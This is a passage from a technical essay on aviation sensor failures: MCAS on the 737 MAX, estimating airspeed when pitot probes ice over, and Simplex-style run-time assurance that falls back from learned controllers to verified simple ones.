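degrees from where it started. With m = 2.5 and p = 1, values chosen for illustration, four cycles add up to 6 degrees in about a minute. A pilot who did not touch the trim switch would have had a single command of at most 2.5 degrees. A pilot who trimmed back fully each time could have kept level indefinitely. Small corrections were the worst response, because each one restarted the system and left most of the previous movement in place.

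The end of Lion Air 610 matches this pattern. According to the KNKT, the first officer did not trim enough to counter the repeated commands, the force needed to pull the column back reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), and the crew could no longer hold altitude. The tail was so far nose-down that the elevators could not raise the nose, the reverse of the problem at Perpignan. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off.

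### What Boeing and the FAA expected of the pilots

Certification had relied on the crew to contain a false activation. Pilots were expected to notice the stabiliser moving, trim back until the column forces were gone and, if the movement continued, follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure, which uses the cutout switches. They also had to work out what was happening quickly, because at 0.27 degrees per second the first command would be complete within ten seconds.

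On the flight just before the accident, the same sensor had set off MCAS, and the pilots used the cutout switches and continued to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior awareness could handle the failure with existing procedures, which was a lot to infer from one flight. The crew's defect report was incomplete, and nobody fixed the sensor before the next departure.

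The KNKT questioned this assumption. Test pilots, who demonstrate compliance during certification, know far more about an aircraft's design than airline pilots do, although their training includes imitating an average crew. The KNKT recommended a larger tolerance in the design, so that a wider range of pilots could handle a failure. It also noted that the many alerts had obscured the problem from the Lion Air crew. The fault that moves the tail also shakes the column and makes the two speed displays disagree, so pilots are likely to take much longer to react to the tail's movement.

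On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway stabiliser procedure while Boeing worked on the software. Four months later, Ethiopian 302 crashed shortly after take-off with 157 people aboard. Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS after an erroneous angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

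The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, accepted the role of MCAS but disputed other parts of the Ethiopian report. It found that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and said the Ethiopians had left out its evidence. It also rejected the finding that crews lacked information, because Boeing had sent operators a description of MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the agency's view that a crew following existing procedures could have recovered. The same article says regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training.

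The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible, and the flight before Lion Air 610 supports that view. But a certification assumption has to hold for almost every crew that encounters the fault, usually for the first time and close to the ground. Only one of the three crews discussed here kept control, and the two that lost it included the crew whose airline had received the new instructions. The FAA's later standard abandoned the assumption and required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out a procedure.

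### The approved redesign

The FAA approved new software in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Both flight control computers now receive the angles from both vanes.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | None | Disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if two valid readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | Acts once per high-angle event, and again only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
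| Size of the movement | A fixed amount each time, with no overall cap | At most 2.5 degrees nose-down in total for each event |
| Authority | Could move the tail beyond what the elevators could counter | Stops while the pilots can still hold level flight with the column alone |

The pilot's trim switches still pause MCAS, but they no longer restart the count. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS moves the tail back to its earlier position, or to the position the pilot has since chosen. As a backstop, the computers compare the tail's position with its position at the first activation and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if the difference reaches a set limit. The FAA does not expect this authority limit ever to be reached.

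Boeing chose the 5.5-degree threshold to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. When the sensors disagree by less than that, the computers take the median of the two current angles and the calculation's previous output. If one vane reads a steady 4 degrees, the other swings between 1 and 8, and the last output was 4, the output stays at 4. If instead one vane reads 5 degrees too high, the output rises only as far as the lower, correct reading, so the faulty vane cannot trigger MCAS by itself. The previous output comes from earlier readings of the same two vanes, however, so it gives no independent evidence about which vane is right.

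The review also uncovered a rare computer fault that could have moved the tail without any sensor error, the kind of internal fault that Airbus suspects on JetBlue 1230. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and shuts off a faulty channel after a total of one second of disagreement. At the MCAS rate, the tail moves only about a quarter of a degree in that time, so the check can act before the fault does harm. The elevators on Qantas 72 moved too fast for such a check to prevent harm. Both computers use the same sensor data so that any difference comes from the computing, which means the check can't detect a false angle-of-attack reading.

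To test how crews would handle the remaining failures, Boeing put four airline crews in a simulator while the FAA observed. The seven scenarios included a vane with an error below the threshold, one that read 40 degrees wrong, and one that broke off just after the speed at which the pilot raises the nose for take-off. Each crew flew at least four scenarios. With only four crews, the test could reveal common mistakes but was unlikely to reveal uncommon ones.

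### Giving up the function

With only two vanes, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is right, as on a 777 with only two working radio altimeters. The MAX's computers therefore switch MCAS off when the vanes disagree. A third vane would have allowed a vote, but the vote could also go wrong, as it did on Lufthansa 1829, when the computers followed two frozen vanes.

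The reversion is latched, so MCAS stays off even if a stuck vane frees itself, whereas the flight directors on Air France 447 came back. The computers also switch off speed trim, a related function that gives the pilot a sense of changing speed. The pilots see a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light, which requires no action from them. A separate "AOA DISAGREE" message appears only when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, so a disagreement of 7 degrees would disable MCAS without a message telling the pilots that the vanes disagree.

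The FAA has said both that the MAX would not meet its rules without MCAS and that it can safely complete a flight without it. Both can be true if the light column forces matter only in rare manoeuvres and vane failures are also rare. But these manoeuvres and vane failures are not fully independent, because the failure that disables MCAS can also set off a false stall warning and make the airspeeds disagree, and a distracted crew that doubts its airspeed is more likely than usual to let the angle of attack rise. Still, losing MCAS is a much smaller loss than losing the A330's stall protection, and MCAS cannot push the nose down if it stays off.

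Boeing said in 2019 that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, but the approved design has an exception. If an air data unit detects an electrical fault in one sensor and marks its data invalid, MCAS keeps working on the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false activation could then move the tail only once, by up to 2.5 degrees. Failures with a common cause, such as ice or careless washing that affects both sensors, would not be independent, but the limit of one activation and the authority limit would still protect against them.

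### A computed third angle

A third source of angle-of-attack data would let the computers keep using the healthy vane instead of disabling the automatic trim. Congress required one in a law passed in December 2022. According to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), every MAX must have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which estimates the angle from other measurements instead of reading it from a third vane. Every MAX must also have a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, which would have helped the crew of Qantas 72 as well.

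Boeing built the system for the MAX 10, the longest version. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that the flight-test programme covered the system, which is meant to simplify cockpit cues and reduce erroneous warnings. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) adds that pilots with an angle-of-attack problem currently have to work through an extensive checklist. Both articles describe benefits for the crew, but neither says that MCAS will stay available when the vanes disagree.

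The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and Boeing expects to deliver the first ones in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Certification triggered the law's deadlines, which AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives as October 2027 for newly built MAX aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service. The older aircraft need new hardware, and Boeing must pay for it, according to the FAA's notice to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Until they are retrofitted, those aircraft will rely on the two vanes and the 5.5-degree comparison.

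The third angle's usefulness depends on the measurements behind it. An estimate built from inertial measurements, like the comparison of pitch and climb angle that would have exposed the frozen vanes at Perpignan, would help settle a disagreement between the vanes. An estimate that relied on airspeed would be weaker, because the MAX corrects airspeed using the vanes' readings, so a bad vane could shift the value meant to check it.

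## Estimating airspeed without pitot probes

The computed angle of attack on the 737 MAX will let the computers check the two vanes. Airbus and Boeing have also used the vanes to compute an airspeed, which can replace the measured one when ice blocks the pitot probes. The computers can solve the lift formula for airspeed because every other quantity in it is available from another source.

### Solving the lift formula for speed

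Lift equals the load factor *n* times the weight *W*, so

n W = ½ ρ V² S C(α)

and therefore

V = √( 2 n W / (ρ S C(α)) )

Accelerometers measure *n*. The weight is the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, the density ρ follows from altitude and temperature, and the manufacturer's tests give the lift coefficient C for each angle of attack. Take an A330 with a mass of 205 tonnes, which weighs about 2.01 million newtons, and a wing area of 362 square metres. At 35,000 feet ρ is about 0.38 kg/m³. If the vanes show an angle at which C is 0.52, and *n* is 1, then

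V = √( 2 × 2,010,000 / (0.38 × 362 × 0.52) ) ≈ 237 m/s

or 461 knots. These inputs are illustrative, but they reproduce the true airspeed that the BEA gives for an A330 at this height and Mach 0.8. The pilots' displays would show an indicated speed of 272 knots.

Temperature is a weak point, since the air data units use the Mach number to work out the outside temperature. In the BEA's example, pitot icing that lowers the measured Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3 also raises the indicated temperature from −54°C to −31°C. The BEA writes the lift formula in a form that avoids this:

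m g = K P C M²

where m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, K is a constant for the aircraft, P is the static pressure and M is the Mach number. A computer can solve this for M without knowing the temperature. Because C also changes with Mach number, it has to guess M, look up C, calculate a new M and repeat until the answer settles.

A cruder method estimates airspeed from the ground speed and the last credible wind. In the same example, the aircraft has a true airspeed of 461 knots and a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 431 knots. When the false airspeed falls to 182 knots, the units calculate a tailwind of 249 knots. A computer that had stored the 30-knot headwind could add it to the ground speed and recover 461 knots. The BEA says pitot blockages by ice crystals usually last a minute or two, so the stored wind would often remain usable, though it would be less reliable near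 a storm, where the wind changes quickly.

### How a one-degree error spreads

According to the BEA, with a constant load factor in calm air, a one-degree increase in angle of attack corresponds to a fall of about 25 knots in indicated speed in cruise, but only 5 knots during take-off or approach. The lift coefficient is small in cruise, so one degree changes it by a large proportion. In the example above, C would rise from 0.52 to about 0.63.

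| Vane error | Estimate in cruise (true value 272 knots) | Estimate on approach (true value 140 knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 1 degree too high | 247 knots | 135 knots |
| Reads 1 degree too low | About 306 knots | About 146 knots |

The approach speed of 140 knots is an assumption, and the bottom row assumes that lift increases linearly with angle of attack. The low reading is more dangerous in cruise. At 35,000 feet the A330's maximum operating speed, Mach 0.86, is roughly 295 knots indicated, so an estimate of 306 knots would look like an overspeed. A pilot who responded by reducing thrust and raising the nose would move the aircraft towards a stall.

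The other inputs matter less. A 2% error in weight changes the estimated speed by 1%, or about 3 knots. The false altitude on Air France 447, about 300 feet too low, would have changed the calculated density by about 1% and the estimated speed by about 0.5%. Load factor matters more than weight or altitude. If the computer had assumed 1 g while the pilot was pulling 1.4, the estimate would have been about 15% too low.

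### Airbus's back-up speed scale

Two years before the Air France 447 accident, Barthe (2007) described in Airbus's safety magazine a back-up speed scale meant to reduce the crew's workload when speed readings were unreliable. It was optional on the A320, A330 and A340 and standard on the A380. It replaced the normal speed scale with coloured bands, and Jean-Michel Roy, Airbus's vice-president for training and flight operations, told FlightGlobal that the pilot's task was to "fly the green". Satellite navigation supplied the altitude, and the radio altimeter took over near the ground.

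The scale depended only on angle of attack and slat and flap position. It did not need weight or load factor, because a wing stalls at a particular angle of attack rather than a particular speed. A pilot who keeps the angle in the green band has a margin above the stall at any weight.

According to Airbus's manual, as quoted by Goldenrivett (2017) on a pilots' forum, the scale appeared when the crew switched off the air data half of all three units, which they could not reverse. This would have removed the stall warning, because its angle of attack came from the same half. *Back-Up Speed Scale (BUSS) in new Aircraft* (2023), a blog copy of Airbus's text, explains that the scale came with a new type of unit that sent the angle through its inertial half instead. The crew could then switch off all the air data and still have a stall warning, though not angle-of-attack protection.

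The scale was also unavailable at the heights where ice crystals usually block probes. In *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, a forum copy of the procedure, Airbus tells crews to use it only below 25,000 feet. Above that height they must leave one air data unit on, to keep the scale from appearing, and fly by a table of pitch and thrust. Pilots who answered a question from Remus T (2013), in *The Airbus Back Up Speed Scale (BUSS)*, suggested two reasons. The scale takes no account of Mach number, which changes the stalling angle at height, and high-altitude icing is usually brief. If the second reason is right, the restriction makes sense, because a crew that switched to the scale would permanently give up good speed readings to deal with a fault that might last a minute. Because of the restriction, the scale would not have helped the Air France crew at 35,000 feet.

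### A speed in knots

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a later version, the digital back-up speed, for suitable A320-family and A330 aircraft. The system calculates a speed from the angle of attack, weight, load factor and flap configuration, and shows it as a number on the normal speed scale. Airbus gives its accuracy as ±15 knots, and the display shows the last digit struck through. By the BEA's figures, 15 knots in cruise corresponds to an error of only about 0.6 degrees in the angle of attack.

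Each pilot has a pushbutton that turns the new display on and off, so the crew can return to the measured speeds when the probes clear. An ECAM procedure shows the status of all three air data units and the back-up speed, and helps the crew choose which speed to use. On Air France 447, the monitoring pilot had no such help when he switched his colleague's display to a unit whose probe was still iced.

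With the digital back-up speed as a check, the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust stay available with one air data unit instead of two. If all three units fail, these systems continue on the back-up speed alone, but only in modes where the pilot selects the targets. If the back-up speed is lost too, the autopilot holds level flight and heading while the automatic thrust keeps the aircraft near the middle of its flight envelope.

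Airbus has added a limit on pitch attitude to alternate law, but does not claim that normal law's angle-of-attack protection survives the loss of air data. The limit applies when the slats and flaps are retracted, and it varies with altitude. The inertial units measure pitch, so ice on the probes cannot remove this limit. It would have restrained a pull like the one on Air France 447, but it does not stop an aircraft that is already sinking from reaching a large angle of attack.

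On the A350, the displays switch between speed sources automatically, and Airbus is extending this to the A380. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) says the aircraft computes a back-up speed from other sensors, including some in the engines, if all the pitot readings are wrong. According to wfpalmer (2018), a contributor to a pilots' forum, these are pressure sensors in the engine cowls, used together with the angle of attack. Airbus argues that an engine is less sensitive to external debris than a pitot probe. That is probably true of insects and tape, but less clear for ice crystals, which can also affect engines.

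### The 787 computes a speed but loses its protections

Boeing's 787 calculates a speed from the angle of attack and inertial data throughout the flight. According to the encyclopedia article *Synthetic air data system*, the calculation uses an accurate lift coefficient and a mass that the system validates after take-off. One way to check the mass is to solve the lift formula for weight instead of speed while the probes work. If all the pitot data fail, the 787 shows the pilots the calculated speed, according to the travel site The Points Guy.

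The ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) describes how this design performed in ice crystals. On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar 787 flying from Melbourne to Singapore with 302 people aboard was cruising at 40,000 feet north of Darwin. The crew had been steering around icing weather because of an order about engine icing, but one area appeared on radar too close to avoid. For about 17 seconds, ice in the pitot-static systems made the voted airspeed erratic and much too low.

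The computed speed revealed the error. When it differs significantly from the voted speed, the 787 displays "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" and disconnects the autopilot. Both happened, so the crew received the message that was missing on Air France 447. But the flight control computers would also revert to secondary mode, which has no envelope protection or autopilot, if the voted speed fell to a very low threshold. The voted speed dropped that low twice, each time for a little over a tenth of a second, and the computers had reverted within five seconds of the first disagreement.

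The reversion was latched and could be undone only on the ground. The probes recovered within seconds, but the pilots had to fly by hand for the rest of the flight, which had four hours left. They jettisoned fuel and landed at Darwin. The aircraft had a good independent speed estimate the whole time, but the designers had not connected it to the rule that removed the protections.

In March 2014, another 787 reverted in the same way after its voted speed fell below 30 knots for a quarter of a second. Four minutes later, the crew followed a published procedure to switch the flight control computers off and on, and regained normal mode. Boeing has since lengthened how long the speed must stay invalid before the computers revert. It also changed how quickly the control column becomes lighter when the measured speed falls. A false low speed had made the column light on a fast aircraft, where an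 abrupt movement could overload the structure. The FAA warned pilots about this danger in 2016.

| System | Inputs | Who selects it | What happens to the protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus back-up speed scale | Angle of attack, slats and flaps | The crew, by switching off all three air data units, with no way back | Normal law's protections are lost, but a stall warning remains |
| Airbus digital back-up speed | Angle of attack, weight, load factor, slats and flaps | The crew, with a reversible pushbutton | Alternate law has a pitch limit, and the autopilot can continue |
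| Automatic switching on the A350 and updated A380 | Other sensors, including those in the engines | The aircraft | Airbus describes only the effect on the displays |
| 787 computed speed | Angle of attack, inertial data, mass | The aircraft | Lost for the rest of the Jetstar flight |

### Learned estimators

Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate speed from signals that no simple formula relates to it. In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) fixed an array of vibration sensors to the inside skin of an aeroshell, a vehicle's protective outer body. Turbulent air makes the skin vibrate in a way that depends on the speed and angle of the flow. They trained a convolutional neural network to estimate both from the vibrations, using data from 16 wind-tunnel runs. Its mean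 error was below 2.27 metres per second (0.21%) for speed and below 0.44 degrees for angle of attack.

Those percentages imply a flow of more than 1,000 metres per second, over four times an airliner's cruising speed. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers held out a stretch from the middle of each run and trained the network on the data just before and after it. The result shows that the network can fill a gap in conditions it has trained on, but not that it can handle a new run at a speed outside its training data. An angle error of 0.44 degrees would also be large for an airliner, since on an A330 in cruise it would shift a lift-based speed estimate by about 11 knots.

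*Learning-based Airflow Inertial Odometry for MAVs using Thermal Anemometers* (2025) describes a network for small drones that estimates velocity from inertial sensors and heated airflow sensors. Its errors on the validation data were mostly within 0.5 metres per second. The researchers recorded four manual flights totalling about 12 minutes, which is very little data for learning what unusual weather looks like.

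*A Narwhal-Inspired Sensing-to-Control Framework for Small Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2025) tests novel conditions more directly. Its networks predict the forces on a small aircraft, whereas a lift-based estimator has to do the reverse and infer airspeed from lift. The researchers compared predictions at a familiar airspeed of 10 metres per second with predictions at 7, 9 and 14. At 14 metres per second, the error of a network with no built-in physics grew markedly, while that of a network with physical constraints such as symmetry grew by only 11.8%. Physical structure therefore seems to help a network extrapolate, although a change of speed in a wind tunnel is much milder than a cloud of ice crystals.

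Ice could affect a learned airspeed estimator in ways that ordinary tests would miss. Rain or ice striking an aircraft's skin would add vibrations that a network trained only on data from dry air had never encountered. The weather that blocks the pitot probes might therefore also mislead the estimator, which would still output an airspeed.

*Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) estimates a drone's airspeed using only its propeller's power and rotation rate, without vanes or probes. This works because the power the propeller needs at a given rotation rate changes with the speed of the air flowing into it. The paper also describes an earlier network that took inertial data, elevator position and measured airflow angles as inputs, so any fault in the angle sensor would affect its output.

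### Frozen vanes and borrowed altitudes

Angle-of-attack vanes are a good check on pitot probes in ice crystals because the two fail differently. The BEA explains that crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but collect inside its tube, and a vane has no tube to block. Incident reports support this. The stall warning sounded in six of the 16 pitot incidents that operators reported to Airbus between 2005 and early 2009, and the measured angles of attack, up to 4.5 degrees, justified it.

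An estimate based on angle of attack fails if the angle-of-attack vanes fail. If the vanes freeze, C(α) is constant for a given flap setting, and the estimate changes only with weight and load factor. On XL Airways 888T, it would have stayed almost constant while the aircraft slowed to 99 knots. The pitot probes were working correctly, so comparing the two speeds would at least have revealed a fault. But a crew trained to treat a disagreement as an airspeed problem might have distrusted the pitot speed, which was correct.

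A source that appears independent may share the same fault. The BEA recounts the loss of an Aeroperu Boeing 757 in October 1996, after maintenance staff left adhesive tape over its static ports. The pilots' speed and altitude readings were wrong, so they relied on the altitude the air traffic controller read to them. That figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, which was sending the same false altitude. The radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface, was independent, but the crew did not act on its readings or on the ground proximity warning, and the aircraft hit the sea.

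### Flying by pitch and power

Pilots can control speed without an airspeed reading. In level flight with the wings level, the pitch angle equals the angle of attack, so the lift formula gives one speed for each pitch angle at a given weight, altitude and flap setting. The pilot sets the pitch for the desired speed and the thrust that balances the drag at that speed. If the aircraft is slightly too fast, the extra lift makes it climb, which reduces its angle of attack and slows it until it settles again. Errors are easy to see because, at 461 knots, a one-degree climb is about 800 feet per minute.

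Airlines print tables of pitch and thrust settings in the cockpit handbook. The method uses pitch from the inertial units and thrust from the engine instruments, so it needs no probes or vanes. The Jetstar crew used their table to hold a safe speed and as an additional check to work out which displayed speed was most accurate.

The crew must think to use this procedure, which is its weakness. A Northwest Boeing 727 stalled and crashed in December 1974 after its crew left the probe heating off. Ice in the probes made the airspeed read too high, and the crew interpreted the stall warning as a sign of excessive speed. The NTSB then asked the FAA to remind pilots to use pitch attitude when airspeed readings are unreliable. In February 1996 a Birgenair 757 with one blocked probe crashed off the Dominican Republic. Investigators found that its pilots never discussed the procedures for false airspeeds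 and never focused on the steep rise in pitch. None of the 13 crews in the BEA's study of later Airbus incidents appears to have used the procedure either.

The table also assumes steady flight. In a stalled aircraft falling at 10,000 feet per minute, the pitch angle can match the table while the angle of attack is far above the stall angle. For this reason the BEA recommended that EASA and the FAA consider requiring an angle-of-attack display for pilots. It argued that only a direct reading would let a crew quickly recognise the wing's condition.

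Airbus's last autopilot mode holds level flight without any air data. It resembles pitch-and-power flying, but the crew doesn't have to remember the technique. It works only with the slats and flaps retracted, so a crew that loses all air data on approach still has to set pitch and thrust from the table.

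## Switching from a learned controller to a simpler one

Alternate law on an Airbus and secondary mode on a Boeing 777 are simple controllers that back up a more capable one. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, generalised this arrangement in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network, provided that a verified simple controller can always take over in time. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis from the same university, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. To switch at the right time, the system needs sensors that measure its state correctly.

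### Using a program that nobody can verify

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and also have a fast one that is too complicated to prove. They can still use the fast one if a small trusted program lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, checks in a single pass that the result is in order, and runs a timer. If the fast program is late or its answer fails the check, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always right however badly the fast program behaves.

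A flight controller is harder to check because there is no quick test of whether an elevator command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead instead. The system accepts the command if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state, and rejects it if it might lead to instability.

The obvious alternative is to build several complex versions and let them vote. Foo, in a slide summary also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives the simple model that Sha used to compare the two. The chance that a program runs for a given time without failing is

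R = e^(−C/E)

where C stands for its complexity and E for the effort spent on developing it. Three versions on the same budget get a third of the effort each, so each has reliability R³. If one version with the whole budget would have a reliability of 0.9, each of the three has about 0.73, and the chance that at least two of them work is

3 × 0.729² − 2 × 0.729³ ≈ 0.82

Voting is therefore less reliable than a single program here, even though the calculation favors voting by assuming that the versions fail independently. Voting is more reliable only when a single program would already be about 96% reliable. Sha concluded that reliability comes mainly from a simple, dependable core and that the number of versions matters less.

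### The recovery region

Any machine has operating limits, such as a maximum engine speed or a minimum airspeed, and a state that respects all of them is admissible. A monitor that waits until the state reaches a limit will switch too late. Foo compares this to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall. Sha therefore uses a smaller set of states, the recovery region, where the system can take control away from the complex controller before the state becomes inadmissible, the simple controller can control the system after the switch, and the state then stays admissible while it settles towards its target.

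When linear equations describe the machine well enough, engineers can find such a region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the simple controller always reduces. Because the quantity only falls, a state that starts inside one of its contours stays inside. The contours are ellipsoids, and a computer can search for the largest one that fits within the limits, whose boundary becomes the switching line. Engineers tune the simple controller to make this region as large as possible, even though its control becomes slower and less smooth, so that the boundary seldom restricts the complex controller.

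Sha's group put an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, on the internet with the scheme running. Anyone could upload a new controller while the pendulum was running, including one with deliberate bugs. The system detected that control was getting worse and took over before the rod fell.

*Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2020) defines the flight envelope as all the states that an aircraft can reach from steady flight, and from which it can return to steady flight, within a set time. The set of states from which it can return is close to a recovery region. The envelope is hard to compute because the work grows steeply with the number of variables. Direct methods had handled four variables, or six when researchers split the problem into parts. Yin and colleagues handled seven for a tailless fighter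 by simulating many flights with the controls at their extremes. They computed the envelope in advance and stored it in a database. In simulation, using the database kept the aircraft out of manoeuvres that would otherwise have ended in loss of control.

The region also depends on what the designers treat as a disturbance. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) computes the states from which an aircraft without thrust can still land safely, assuming the worst possible gusts and modelling errors within fixed limits. It also lets the aircraft exceed its normal limits for a restricted time, with a penalty. This resembles Ron Rogers's argument for letting Airbus pilots use some of the structure's reserve strength.

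Sha's aviation example is the 777. Its normal controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller came from control laws that had flown on the 747 for more than 25 years. In his account, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of the secondary one. This is a sound defence against mistakes in the new software. But a 777 also switches to secondary mode when it loses its air data, and the simpler controller then lacks those measurements too.

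Sha also counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. He describes a pump that lets a hospital patient press a button for more painkiller and must stay safe whatever the patient does. On Air France 447, two pilots whose behaviour nobody had verified were instead the fallback for verified automation, which handed them the aircraft when its inputs failed.

### Stopping before a wall

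A car driving towards a wall shows how the switching rule works and what can defeat it. A learned controller drives, and the simple controller does only one thing, which is to brake as hard as possible. If full braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second, the stopping distance from speed v is

d = v² / (2 × 5)

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop. The recovery region is therefore every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is at least v²/10. The monitor lets the learned controller drive as long as the car is inside this region and would still be inside it after the next command.

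Real sensors have errors. Suppose the speed reading may be wrong by up to 1 m/s and the position by up to 0.5 metres. When the monitor reads 10 m/s, the car may be doing 11, and the wall may be half a metre closer than the reading shows. The switching distance has to cover the worst case:

11² / 10 + 0.5 = 12.6 metres

Delay increases this distance. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² between checks, the car may travel another 1.1 metres and gain 0.3 m/s before the brakes come on, which raises it to about 14.4 metres. Engineers can calculate all of this beforehand, and as long as the errors and delays stay within their limits, the car won't hit the wall, whatever the learned controller does.

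Now suppose the speed sensor reads 10 m/s while the car is doing 14. Stopping takes 19.6 metres, but the monitor, without the allowance for delay, does not switch to the simple controller until the wall is 12.6 metres away. The simple controller then brakes fully, as verified, and the car hits the wall at about 8.4 m/s. Neither controller has malfunctioned, but the switch came seven metres too late because the false reading placed the car inside the recovery region.

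An icy road could make the fallback necessary and could easily produce this reading too. Most cars measure speed from the rotation of the wheels, and a braked wheel that slips on ice turns more slowly than the car is moving, so the reading is too low and the monitor switches late. Ice also lengthens the stopping distance. If it halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a car doing 14 m/s needs 39 metres to stop, about three times the distance at which the monitor would switch.

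An error in the other direction would be harmless here. If the sensor read 14 m/s when the car was travelling at 10 m/s, the monitor would brake at 23 metres and the car would stop about 13 metres short. A false alarm like that can be dangerous in an aircraft. Simplex assumes that the simple controller is at least as safe as the complex one, which is true of braking when nothing is behind the car. Alternate law is not always as safe as normal law, because it lacks stall protection and leaves a surprised crew in charge.

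The fallback in this example brakes fully without using the speed reading, so the false reading delays the braking but cannot change its force. Airbus's direct law has the same advantage because its gains depend only on the slats and flaps. A gentler fallback that adjusted its braking to the measured speed would be more comfortable for the passengers, but the false reading would then affect both when it took over and how hard it braked.

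Sha's guarantee holds only if engineers verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts run on time, and that the simple component works despite every fault in a stated fault model. A false speed reading does not come from the complex software, so the guarantee covers it only if the designers add it to the fault model. Otherwise, a car can crash even though the proof is correct.

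### A filter instead of a switch

Designers of run-time assurance for neural networks often prefer to correct a command slightly over rejecting it. Such a filter uses a barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or more when the state is safe. In the braking example it is the distance to spare:

h = d − v² / 10

If h is large, the learned controller can do as it likes. As h approaches zero, the filter limits how fast h may fall. If a is the car's acceleration towards the wall, the rate of change of h is −v − va/5. The filter requires this rate plus αh to be at least zero, where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Solving for a gives

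a ≤ 5 (αh / v − 1)

At 10 m/s, with α equal to 1 per second and a learned controller that keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter acts as follows:

| Distance to the wall | h | Largest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² | +2 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

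With the filter, passengers feel progressively firmer braking instead of the single emergency stop the switch would have caused. However, the filter relies on speed and distance measurements for every command, whereas a switch that latches to full braking relies on them only to decide when to act. If the measured speed is 10 m/s but the true speed is 14 m/s, then 15 metres from the wall the filter allows braking as gentle as 2.5 m/s², although the car can no longer stop in time even with full braking.

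### A hazard analysis of a neural wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) is a hazard analysis of filters of this kind from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors. It considers a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, would fly a test aircraft into formation beside a lead aircraft with a human pilot. One reason to bound the network during flight is that proving an autonomous controller safe by testing alone might take hundreds of billions of hours.

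Three safeguards would surround the network:

| Safeguard | What it watches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Distance to the lead aircraft and to the edge of the permitted airspace | Replaces the network's command with the nearest safe one |
| Envelope protection monitor | Angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factors, roll, and movement of the control surfaces | Disconnects the network and the filter, and gives control to the safety pilot |
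| Safety pilot | Everything, including the view outside | Takes over at any time |

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command u that minimises the squared distance to the network's desired command while satisfying every barrier condition. Each condition has the same form as the one for the car, with the aircraft's equations of motion in place of the car's. If the desired command already satisfies them all, the filter passes it on unchanged.

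The envelope monitor is part of the test aircraft, which is either the X-62A VISTA (a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft) or a converted Learjet. It enforces a smaller envelope than the aircraft's real one, which leaves the pilot room to recover after a disconnection. The filter has to work inside these limits, but the analysis does not specify how far inside. A small margin would let noise trip the monitor and end tests unnecessarily, while a large one would restrict the network.

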